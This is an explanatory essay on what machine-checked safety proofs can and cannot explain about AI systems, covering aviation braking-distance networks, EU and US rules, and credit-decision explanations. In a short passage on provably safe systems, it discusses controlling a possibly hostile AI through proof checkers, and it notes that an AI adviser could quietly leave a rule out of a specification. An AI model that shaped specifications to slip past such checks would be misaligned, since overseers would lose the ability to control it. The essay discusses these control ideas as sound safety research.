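In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an attempt to extend this kind of proof to powerful AI systems. It has three parts: a world model, which mathematically describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds research on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

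Critics, including Andrew Dickson in a 2024 essay, doubt that anyone can model biology or human behaviour accurately enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees. Barwise similarly wrote in 1989 that modelling the solar system is easy compared with modelling a computer's users. Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for many possible behaviours where nobody knows the right one. But allowing for more behaviours makes safety harder to prove, and a model that allowed for every behaviour of the intruder aircraft would leave ACAS Xu with no guarantee.

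The approach works best where a few equations describe the surroundings. Bak and Tran's study applies it to two aircraft in flight, with a 500-foot limit and a backward search. Even a failed proof can be valuable, since the study's attempt uncovered near misses that simulation would probably not have found.

Even a successful proof may reveal little about the AI. In Selvaraj and colleagues' model, the ordinary driving software is a black box that can request any acceleration within fixed limits, and the safety controller overrides dangerous requests. If the controller is correct, the proof holds whether the black box contains a neural network, a human driver or a random number generator. The proof explains why the car is safe without referring to the AI, so an engineer can't use it to find out why the AI keeps requesting dangerous accelerations.

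Bak and Tran's proof uses only a list of the networks' outputs. They note that their method works for any size or type of network because it never examines the layers. A guarantee that covers many possible AIs is useful to an engineer who expects to replace the AI, but because it covers many, it can't explain what is distinctive about any one of them.

### Proofs around a language model

Most of what engineers can prove about a system built on a language model concerns the software around the model. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a pipeline from the company Ascendr that estimates how far a product matches a patent claim. AI software splits the claim into elements and scores how well the product matches each one. A Lean program then combines the scores, taking into account which elements depend on others, and issues a certificate.

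Lean has checked that the core calculation equals the weighted average in its definition and always gives a result between 0 and 100. The arguments for most of the other analyses are still informal sketches, including the analysis of how sensitive a result is to the reading of a disputed term. Koomullil also requires an audit of each certificate's axioms, because Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that makes it accept an unfinished proof.

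If a patent claim has two independent, equally important elements that score 0.9 and 0.8, the coverage is 85%. If the second score should have been 0.1, the right figure is 50%, but the certificate for 85% is still valid because it covers only the calculation from the given scores. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which doesn't check whether the user typed the right numbers. A patent lawyer could use the certificate to trace how the scores produced the total, but not to find out why the AI gave the product 0.8 on the second element.

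The specification can also cause problems. Under patent law's all-elements rule, a product infringes only if it has every element of the claim. A plain weighted average would give a product with nine of ten equally weighted elements a score of 90%, even though it lacks a required element. Koomullil has tried the pipeline only on an invented claim about a memory module and leaves comparison with decided cases for later.

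### Watching for the model to fail

Mitsch accepts that no proof can cover the final step from model to real system, because part of the system is physics that nobody engineered. The proposed remedy is ModelPlex, which turns a proved model into conditions that a computer can check while the system runs. The conversion is itself proved correct, so readings that violate the conditions show that the system has departed from the model.

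For the braking car, the model predicts that half a second of braking at 5 m/s² reduces the speed from 20 to 17.5 m/s. If the sensors show 18 m/s, the brakes are delivering only 4 m/s², and a monitor can report that the proof no longer applies. That report might come too late to prevent a crash. If the car began to brake 40 m from the obstacle, it has now covered 9.5 m and needs another 40.5 m to stop, but has only 30.5 m left.

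Monitors are more useful before an emergency. Mitsch suggests running them on test data to see which parts of the model the tests covered, and over a system's lifetime to detect gradual wear. Gentle braking at a traffic light won't reveal the brakes' maximum, but a regular full-strength brake test could show that B has fallen before anyone relies on the old value. Real sensors are also imprecise, so a monitor has to check whether any behaviour the model permits could have produced the readings.

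Another remedy is to publish the assumptions. An investigator can use Bak and Tran's list to ask specific questions, such as whether the intruder turned or the drone followed the advice late. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that such lists also need maintenance. Dykstra's conditions for relying responsibly on a system nobody fully understands include stating assumptions explicitly, making unknowns visible and keeping both up to date as the system changes. A proof based on B = 5 m/s² should lose its approval when a garage fits weaker brakes, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing the change.

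### Does idealisation harm a proof more than a mechanistic explanation?

Every explanation simplifies. Paulson points out that Newton's laws are accurate enough to land people on the Moon, although they fail for electrons and black holes. Barwise adds that nearly true assumptions lead to nearly true conclusions only if the world is continuous enough. Software often isn't continuous enough. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, and the sabotaged networks of Szász and colleagues behave much like that.

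Such exceptions do more damage to a guarantee than to a mechanistic explanation, because a single near miss refutes the claim that near misses never happen. The Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, leaves out much of the model's computation but still predicted what would happen when researchers changed its features.

Mechanistic explanations also idealise, since circuit graphs hold attention fixed and replace parts of the network with trained substitutes. Researchers can measure the resulting errors by running the real network, including its rounding, but only on the inputs they try. A proof covers every input in the abstract model, but researchers have to examine the real system to measure how well the model fits it.

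The reason inside a proof can still hold when its guarantee no longer does. If the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed, the guarantee is lost, but an engineer can put the new value of B into the invariant and get the right stopping distance. They can't adjust the proof by 2,000 speed bands in this way.

Engineers can also choose simplifications that err only on the safe side. Suppose the proof assumes that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², and uses the invariant v² ≤ 8(m − x). If the true braking rate is b, the left side falls at the rate 2bv and the right side at 8v. The inequality therefore still holds for any b of 4 or more, even if b varies from moment to moment. The proof no longer needs an exact braking rate, only a lower limit that a mechanic can test. But a car at 20 m/s has to start braking 50 m from the obstacle, even when its brakes could stop it in 40 m.

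## What do engineers and regulators need from an explanation?

A regulator may only need to know that a car which starts braking 50 m from an obstacle will stop in time. An engineer who wants to let the car drive faster also needs to know why it starts braking 10 m earlier than its brakes require.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives a general account of such differences, starting from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. Under this definition, a system is opaque to a person if that person doesn't know the facts that matter for explaining it. The same system can therefore be clear to a regulator and opaque to an engineer.

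Zednik divides the people around a system by role, using the example of a program that assesses loan applications. Bank staff enter the data or act on the result, and applicants are affected by the decision. Creators build and maintain the program. Examiners check that it complies with the law, audit it, or investigate it after something has gone wrong. These people may ask what the program does, why that suits its task, how it does it, and where in the machine it happens. Creators need to know how it works because they must find and change the variables that turn inputs into outputs. An examiner checking compliance often needs to know only what the program does, but after an accident may also need to know how it works.

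The table applies this approach to the questions that engineers and regulators ask about safety.

| Question | Proof | Interpretability result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system ever break this rule? | Answers it for every input in the model | Seldom answers it | Can find a violation but can't rule one out |
| Where does it fail? | A failed proof can give an example | Can suggest where to look | Finds some failures |
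| Why does it fail there? | Seldom answers it | Answers it, if the account is faithful | Can confirm a suspected cause |
| How large is the safety margin? | Gives a guaranteed minimum | Seldom answers it | Gives a maximum, by finding a failure |
| What would this change do? | Usually needs a new proof | Can predict the effect | Shows the effect on the inputs tried |
| Does the real system match the model? | Doesn't answer it | Doesn't answer it | Answers it for the conditions tried |
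| Is this the right rule? | Doesn't answer it | Can reveal a missing rule | Can reveal a missing rule |

### Finding faults and measuring margins

Engineers often learn most from a verifier when a proof fails, because the verifier may then return a counterexample. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu recommend using counterexamples to understand a network and to retrain it.

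A proof can fail even when the network has no fault. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives the example of a toy network that decides whether an aircraft should land or go around. Interval bounds were too wide to prove that the network always answers "land" when the runway length is 2,500. The network did always answer "land" in that case, so the engineer needed a more precise analysis rather than a better network.

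A single genuine counterexample also seldom reveals its cause, so engineers have more work to do after finding one. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied an experimental Boeing system in which a network tracks the centreline of a runway. They ran the system in a flight simulator, sorted its failures into distinct kinds, and confirmed the cause of each kind with specially designed tests. Retraining then eliminated several of these kinds of failure. The failures came from simulation, but engineers could treat a verifier's counterexamples in the same way.

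A verifier can also measure a safety margin, which is the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. Suppose it proves that no change of up to 0.10 alters the answer, then finds a change of 0.20 that does. The margin lies between 0.10 and 0.20. The engineer can test 0.15 next, and each further test halves the range.

Grese and Pasareanu describe two refinements. One measures the distance to a particular mistake, such as labelling a driver with fast reactions as slow. The other changes one input at a time to show how sensitive the answer is to each. These single-input figures need careful reading because inputs can act together. Suppose the answer changes when 1 − a − b falls to zero, and a and b both start at 0. Either input has to reach 1 if it changes alone, but if both change, each only has to reach 0.5.

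Most of these results concern a small region around one input. An engineer can cover more inputs by grouping similar examples that share a correct answer, then using a verifier to find how far from each group's centre the network's answer stays the same. Grese and Pasareanu suggest checking inputs against these verified regions while the system runs. If an input falls outside them, the system can treat the network's answer with more caution, though the input isn't necessarily dangerous.

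### A network that estimates braking distance

Pilots about to land need to know whether the runway is long enough for them to stop. Detailed physical models calculate this, but they need too much memory and computing time to run on board. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes work at Airbus on small neural networks that imitate such a model.

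If the network's estimate is too long, the pilots may abandon a landing they could have completed, but if it is too short, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. The safety rule therefore requires that the network's estimate never be below the physical model's.

Networks from ordinary training broke this rule in more than half of the test cases. Adding a fixed distance to every estimate removed nearly all the violations but made the estimates less accurate, raising the mean squared error from just over 5 to at least 94. With this adjustment, a statistical argument guaranteed with very high confidence that at most 4 cases in 10,000 would break the rule, but only for cases drawn in the same way as the test data.

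A proof can cover every case, and one of the proofs that Ducoffe describes also contains a reason that engineers can use. It relies on monotony, which here means that a higher speed never gives a shorter distance. By the formula from the braking car, v²/2B, with B = 5 m/s², an aircraft needs 360 m to stop from 60 m/s and 490 m from 70 m/s. If the network's estimate is at least 490 m at 60 m/s and never falls as speed rises, it is at least 490 m at every speed from 60 to 70 m/s. The aircraft never needs more than 490 m in that range, so one check at 60 m/s is enough to show that the network doesn't underestimate the distance at any of those speeds.

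Engineers can also use this argument to understand the safety margin. At 60 m/s the estimate is 130 m too long because the checks are 10 m/s apart. With checks at 60 and 61 m/s, the excess would be 12.1 m. The proof assumes that both the network and the physical model are monotone, so engineers would have to repeat the work if a new braking system stopped the aircraft in a shorter distance from some higher speeds than from lower ones.

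Applying the idea to many inputs is much harder. Ducoffe presents results in which a network with this guarantee had a root-mean-square error of 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary one. Researchers are still looking for designs that make such proofs easier. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) presents networks whose structure lets engineers bound the output over a whole region by running the network twice.

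The design of other networks does not guarantee that they are monotone, so engineers have to find out whether training made them monotone. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis written with Airbus, Vidot (2022) checked a braking-distance network with 59 ReLUs and 15 inputs. Ten of the inputs describe the states of the aircraft's four brakes. From best to worst, each brake can be normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released. The rule was that if the brakes get worse and nothing else changes, the estimated distance must not get shorter.

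Vidot's query contains two copies of the network, which receive the same inputs except that one is given worse brakes. For each region of inputs, a solver checks whether the copy given worse brakes can output a shorter distance than the other copy, and whether it can output one that isn't shorter. If it can't output a shorter distance, the rule that worse brakes must not shorten the distance holds throughout the region. If it can output only shorter distances, the rule fails throughout. If both are possible, the program divides the region and repeats the checks on each part.

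After one round, the share of the input space that breaks the rule was known to be between 0.03% and 11.57%. After five rounds, Vidot had narrowed the range to between 1.39% and 1.61%, in less than ten hours on a laptop.

The network therefore failed, but the engineers could see which changes in the brakes led to violations, and at which values of the other inputs. Vidot argues that such a network could still be part of a certified aircraft, because safety is a property of the whole system. A simpler function that engineers can certify by traditional methods could take over when the inputs enter a region where the network may violate the rule.

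The map doesn't show how large the violations are, which Vidot planned to estimate next. It also doesn't show which of the network's two figures is wrong in each violation. If the network gives 1,500 m with altered brakes and 1,480 m with the same brakes in emergency mode, the first figure may be harmlessly long or the second dangerously short. Because most aircraft land with normal brakes, the share of the input space with violations isn't the share of landings affected. Finding out why the network breaks the rule would require studying its units.

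### What aviation regulators accept

Pagetti (2023) defines certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations, and notes that the accepted way to make this argument is to rely on mature standards. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. Since 2011, its formal methods supplement, DO-333, has allowed developers to use proofs in place of some reviews and tests.

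DO-333 requires developers to show that a formal method is sound, justify every assumption in the analysis, and still run some tests on the computer that the aircraft will use. Neural networks would need such tests too. Ducoffe warns that verification tools work mainly on the version of a network that data scientists use, and give no assurance that a proven property will still hold when engineers build the network into an aircraft.

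The standards require something close to an explanation of the software, although DO-333 doesn't require anyone to find the proof illuminating. Developers must trace code back to the requirements so that they can find code that serves no stated purpose. Nobody can trace an individual weight in a trained network this way. Vidot points out that engineers are supposed to write the requirements under these standards, while in machine learning the training data partly determine what the program should do. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel studied a network that detects runway signs and likewise concluded that several aspects of machine learning are incompatible with existing assurance standards.

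In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal to fill this gap, which is not yet in force. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the requirements include robustness, explainability and human oversight, and are stricter for AI that has more authority or whose failures would be more serious.

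EASA's guidance treats learning assurance and explainability as separate concepts. Learning assurance is evidence that developers chose the data, trained the network and verified it properly, and a proof fits well in this category. Vidot's analysis partly meets the objective in EASA's 2021 guidance of verifying a trained model against its requirements. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues expect that future regulations may make formal verification of monotony mandatory (*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, 2024).

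Explainability means giving people understandable and relevant information about how the system reaches its results. A pilot has seconds to use that information and can't act on a certificate, but a display could warn the pilot that current conditions lie outside the verified regions. Engineers who investigate a fault later have more time, but they need to know the causes that the proof leaves out.

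### What the EU AI Act requires

One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act puts its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Articles 11 and 13 are among the three that come closest to asking for a proof or an explanation. Article 11 deals with documentation, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. Article 13 concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system.

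| Provision | What the provider owes | What a proof can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Up-to-date technical documentation, including the system's general logic, main design choices, assumptions, test results and risk management | A verified property and its exact assumptions, but not the reasons for the design |
| Article 13 | A system whose output deployers can interpret, with instructions that state its purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks | The conditions under which a guarantee holds, in plain language |
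| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Strong evidence of robustness against the changes in the specification, but not against others |

None of these provisions requires a formal proof or a mechanistic explanation. A provider could probably meet Article 15 with good tests, and Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic, not the role of each unit. A proof is therefore useful evidence for Article 15 and a modest part of the technical documentation for Article 11, but it helps little with Article 13 unless somebody explains its assumptions to the deployer in plain terms.

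These articles don't apply directly to the braking-distance network, because the Act leaves aircraft to aviation law. It instead requires future aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account, which is why EASA wrote its proposal. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that a 2026 amendment to the Act also changed the civil aviation regulation.

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, so the articles are law but providers don't yet have to comply with them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.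 The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment delayed the deadlines without solving the problem.

### Could proof make explanation unnecessary?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that safety doesn't require people to understand an AI system. Even an inscrutable and hostile AI, they say, can be made to supply a proof with every program or action it proposes. Finding the proof may take superhuman intelligence, but a simple checker can confirm it with little computation, and secure hardware would run only what has a valid proof. The same reasoning underlies Guaranteed Safe AI.

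They compare this with medicine, where a company must convince a regulator that a drug meets safety standards before selling it. The comparison helps their case more than they say, because doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without fully knowing how the drugs work. An explanation, by contrast, may be persuasive but wrong, like the XOR account of the two-input network.

In the 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake and can achieve most of their actual goals by other means. For example, auditors can find out whether a lending program discriminates by comparing its decisions for different groups, without knowing how it makes them.

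These arguments work wherever a rule captures everything that matters. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. If a proof establishes this for the real machine, the machine's owner loses little by not understanding the proof.

Their plan still relies on explanation at an earlier step. They expect that the most powerful programs in use will generally not be neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify. AI would write ordinary code, or use mechanistic interpretability to turn what a network has learned into code. A machine could do this work without anyone reading the result, but somebody or something has to work out what the network does.

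The specification is the harder problem. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of it, with advanced AI helping to make sure it includes every desirable property. A proof checker protects people from an AI that offers a false proof, but not from an AI adviser that leaves a rule out of the specification. People need to understand the system and its dangers well enough to notice the omission.

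Even honest experts overlook hazards. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics changes. A proof can also miss a hazard for much more ordinary reasons. A network that answered "2,000 m" for every landing would satisfy Vidot's rule, because worse brakes would never shorten the estimate. Anyone who knew how that network worked would see the danger at once, but so would anyone who tested it on a few landings. Interpretability researchers can explain only part of what large models do, so for now varied testing is the more dependable way to find hazards that nobody listed.

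Accident investigators have less use for tests, because they need to know what happened in one case. Suppose an aircraft runs off a runway, and a proof shows that the network never gives a shorter distance than the physical model. If the proof applies to the software on board, investigators can turn to the physical model, the sensors and the crew. But if the landing was in one of the regions where Vidot's rule fails, they know only that the network's estimates were in the wrong order there. To prevent another accident, they have to find out what in the network or its training data caused the wrong order, and whether it affects other landings.

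Finally, a counterexample may show that the rule is wrong rather than the network. Urban checked the toy landing network against the rule that altitude alone must not change its advice. The analysis found a violation on a runway of length 1,864. With the other inputs fixed, the network's estimated distance is about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and just over 1,864 at the highest, so the advice changes from "land" to "go around". If "altitude" means the aircraft's height when the network makes the calculation, this is a fault. If it means the height of the airport, the estimate should increase with altitude, because aircraft land faster in thin air and need more runway to stop. The verifier would report the same violation in both cases, so an engineer needs to know some aerodynamics to decide whether to retrain the network or rewrite the rule.

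## What do people affected by a decision need?

An engineer who finds a fault in a network can retrain it or rewrite the rule, but someone whose application the network has rejected can only correct the company's data, argue that the decision was wrong, or change their circumstances and apply again. To do any of these, they need to know something about why the network rejected it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

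The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what such a person can demand in the EU. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy, and the operator relied on it. When CK asked how the company had reached this result, the company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

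The company claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already told CK enough. CK went to a second court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, and the value the formula gave to each factor. The expert also wanted the scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

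Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if its system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian court could, however, accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.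 Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent to CK differed from the result behind the refusal. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court of Justice did not rule on machine-checked proofs, but its reasoning suggests that a certificate would not count as an explanation either. If a formula is too complex for a customer, so are the tens of thousands of vectors in a typical ACAS Xu certificate. A theorem about all applicants doesn't describe what happened to one applicant's data. The theorem's statement may be short and clear enough for a company to include in an explanation. The company would still have to add the reasons for the particular decision.

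Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, object that the court neglected experts in its judgment. A customer may not understand a formula, but a specialist could simplify it, audit it and help the customer sue. A consumer group could likewise use a program to check a certificate that none of its members could read. The court said only that a formula is not enough as an explanation, so its judgment still allows experts to examine one as well.

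### A second European right, not yet in use

The GDPR provisions cover decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person affected can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit, but only where no other EU law already provides it.

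Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable. But the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, among other rules, to 2 December 2027. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that under its original proposal, Article 86 would have no practical effect while the classification rules were on hold. For now, a refused borrower therefore has to rely on the GDPR.

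BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation should contain whatever people need to use their other rights. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the system used.

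### Three explanations of a refused loan

Suppose a lender's network gives each applicant a score and approves those who reach 30:

score = (monthly income − monthly debt payments) / 100 + 2 × (years in current job, counting at most 5)

The network also receives the applicant's sex, but its weights give this no effect. A woman who earns €2,400, pays €400 towards debts and has been in her job for three years gets 20 + 6 = 26, so the lender refuses her.

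The lender could offer her a proof that sex alone never changes the outcome. A verifier can produce one by comparing two copies of the network whose applications differ only in the applicant's sex, much as Vidot compared two copies with different brakes.

The second option is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the outcome. There are three here: she would have succeeded with €400 more income, €400 less in debt payments, or two more years in her job.

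She would learn from a mechanistic account that the network subtracts debt payments from income, adds up to 10 points for time in the current job, and compares the total with 30.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018) to help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it and find out how to get a better one. The table compares all three explanations against those aims.

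| Explanation | Understanding the refusal | Contesting it | Changing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about sex | Rules out one possible reason | Undermines one complaint | Doesn't help |
| Counterfactual | Shows which change would have been enough | Helps if the lender has a figure wrong | Gives a target |
| Mechanistic account | Shows how all the factors combine | Also lets her challenge the rule itself | Lets her work out other targets |

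Suppose she has repaid her debt, but the lender's records still show payments of €400. She can learn from the counterfactual about debt that she would have got the loan without this error. The proof about sex gives her no reason to check the debt figure. With the mechanistic account, she could also work out that one more year in the job combined with €200 less in debt payments would have been enough, since 22 + 8 = 30. She might also ask why the lender penalises people who have recently moved to a better job.

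Perhaps nobody can give such a short account of a real network with thousands of units. A circuit graph with hundreds of features would probably fail the Court of Justice's test for the same reason a formula would. A counterfactual is easier to produce because the lender only has to run the network on altered applications.

The proof about sex also does not rule out a kind of discrimination that the applicant may care about. A male colleague with the same income and debts but five years in his job scores 20 + 10 = 30 and gets the loan. If women change jobs more often because of career breaks, the network will refuse more women than men with similar finances, and the proof will still be valid.

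Under Regulation B, the US federal rule on credit discrimination, applicants could once use such a pattern as evidence against a lender that had no adequate business justification. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that an amendment now requires proof of intentional discrimination. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. The proof about sex has therefore become more useful to lenders, although a lender that chose the job rule to exclude women would also pass it.

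An applicant could learn more from other theorems. Because time in the job adds at most 10 points, a verifier could prove that nobody with less than €2,000 a month left after debt payments can get a loan. An applicant with €1,800 left would then know that no amount of time in the job would have been enough. The theorem covers every possible application, but it still answers this applicant's question because it concerns the figure that made approval impossible.

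### What an American lender has to say

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, US lenders have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice to the woman in the example could list only "length of employment" and "debt obligations". She would know where to look for errors, but not that two more years or €400 would have changed the decision.

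The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant. The other, Circular 2022-03, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms.

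The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It explained that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that guidance generally isn't binding. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, with or without guidance from the bureau, because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation. The 2026 amendment to Regulation B mainly covered other subjects, which Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* lists as unintended discriminatory effects, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that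 the bureau issued new guidance, Circular 2026-03, on 5 May 2026. The withdrawn Circular 2022-03 has a very similar number and subject, so the article may have confused the two.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

A method for finding counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. To compare €400 more income with two more years in a job, it has to put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. If incomes typically vary by €800 and time in a job by two years, the changes count as 0.5 and 1, so the method reports the income change. The applicant may have no prospect of a pay rise but enough savings to clear her debt, so the "smallest" change would be the least useful to her.

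A lender can also choose which reasons to disclose. Suppose its network added 4 points for applications from the wealthier postcode across the road. The woman's score of 26 would have been 30 if she had lived there, but the lender could mention only the €400 of income and still be telling the truth. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that companies have an interest in picking flattering examples and that outsiders can't easily detect this without access to the model. They want a neutral body, probably a public one, to examine the model and produce standard explanations.

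Safety proofs can make counterfactuals more dependable. An ordinary counterfactual covers one altered application, and nothing guarantees that a network which approves an income of €2,800 will also approve €2,900. A verifier could prove that the network approves every applicant who earns at least €2,800, pays at most €400 towards debts and has spent at least three years in the job. The woman could then aim for a range instead of an exact figure. The guarantee would last only until the lender retrained the network, so she would also need to know how long the lender would honour it.

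### What people want and use

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, reviews research on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. Explanations are also selective, since people pick one or two causes from many and don't expect to hear the rest.

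The best answer therefore depends on the contrast the person has in mind. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approved her, the answer can mention income, debt or time in the job. If she asks why it refused her but approved her colleague, only time in the job is relevant, because the two have the same income and debts. A certificate has to cover every case, so it can't be selective. The theorem about sex is about a contrast between men and women, which she may not have asked about.

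Experiments partly support counterfactuals. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. People who saw counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than people who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than people who saw causal explanations, which named the factors behind a decision. Participants were nevertheless more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore prefer counterfactuals even where they helped people predict decisions no better than causal explanations did.

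Seeing a whole model can even make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. This fits the Court of Justice's view that a formula is not enough, although the participants were using a model's advice and had not been turned down by one.

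In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three studies of whether people thought automated decisions were just. The studies used imagined cases, such as loan applications, and several styles of explanation, including one that told people what would have had to change to get a different decision. The style affected people's judgments mainly when they compared several styles. A real applicant normally sees only one, so a better style may do little to make a refusal seem fair.

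None of these studies gave people a machine-checked proof, so the claim that most applicants would get little from a certificate is an inference, though a fairly safe one. It is not yet known whether a short proved statement would change how they see a decision.

### Proving that the lender followed its own rule

Some applicants may care less about the reasons than about whether the lender treated them like everyone else. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They propose using cryptography, which could work for the lender as follows:

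1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the network without revealing it, like a sealed envelope.
2. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the network in the envelope gives this result for this applicant's data, but reveals nothing else about the network.
3. The applicant, or someone acting for them, runs a program that checks the proof against the published commitment.

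Such a proof would have helped CK. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a very good score while the operator relied on a bad one. A fixed model can't give both results for the same data, so the company could not have produced valid proofs of both from the same commitment. CK could also have checked her score without seeing other people's. The Court of Justice's solution, in which a regulator or court examines the company's secrets, also protects the company, but it takes longer and the customer has to trust the examiner.

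Later work applies the same idea to explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses LIME, a popular method that runs a model on many variations of one application and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which inputs matter most for similar applications. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the company used the committed model and followed the prescribed procedure to produce the explanation.

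This partly answers Langenbucher and Bauer's worry, because a company can no longer invent an explanation. The company could still mislead people if the procedure is poor, since a weighted sum may fit a complicated model badly. The lender would also have to commit in advance to a rule for choosing between counterfactuals and prove that it had followed the rule. Otherwise it could prove that €400 more income would have been enough without mentioning the postcode.

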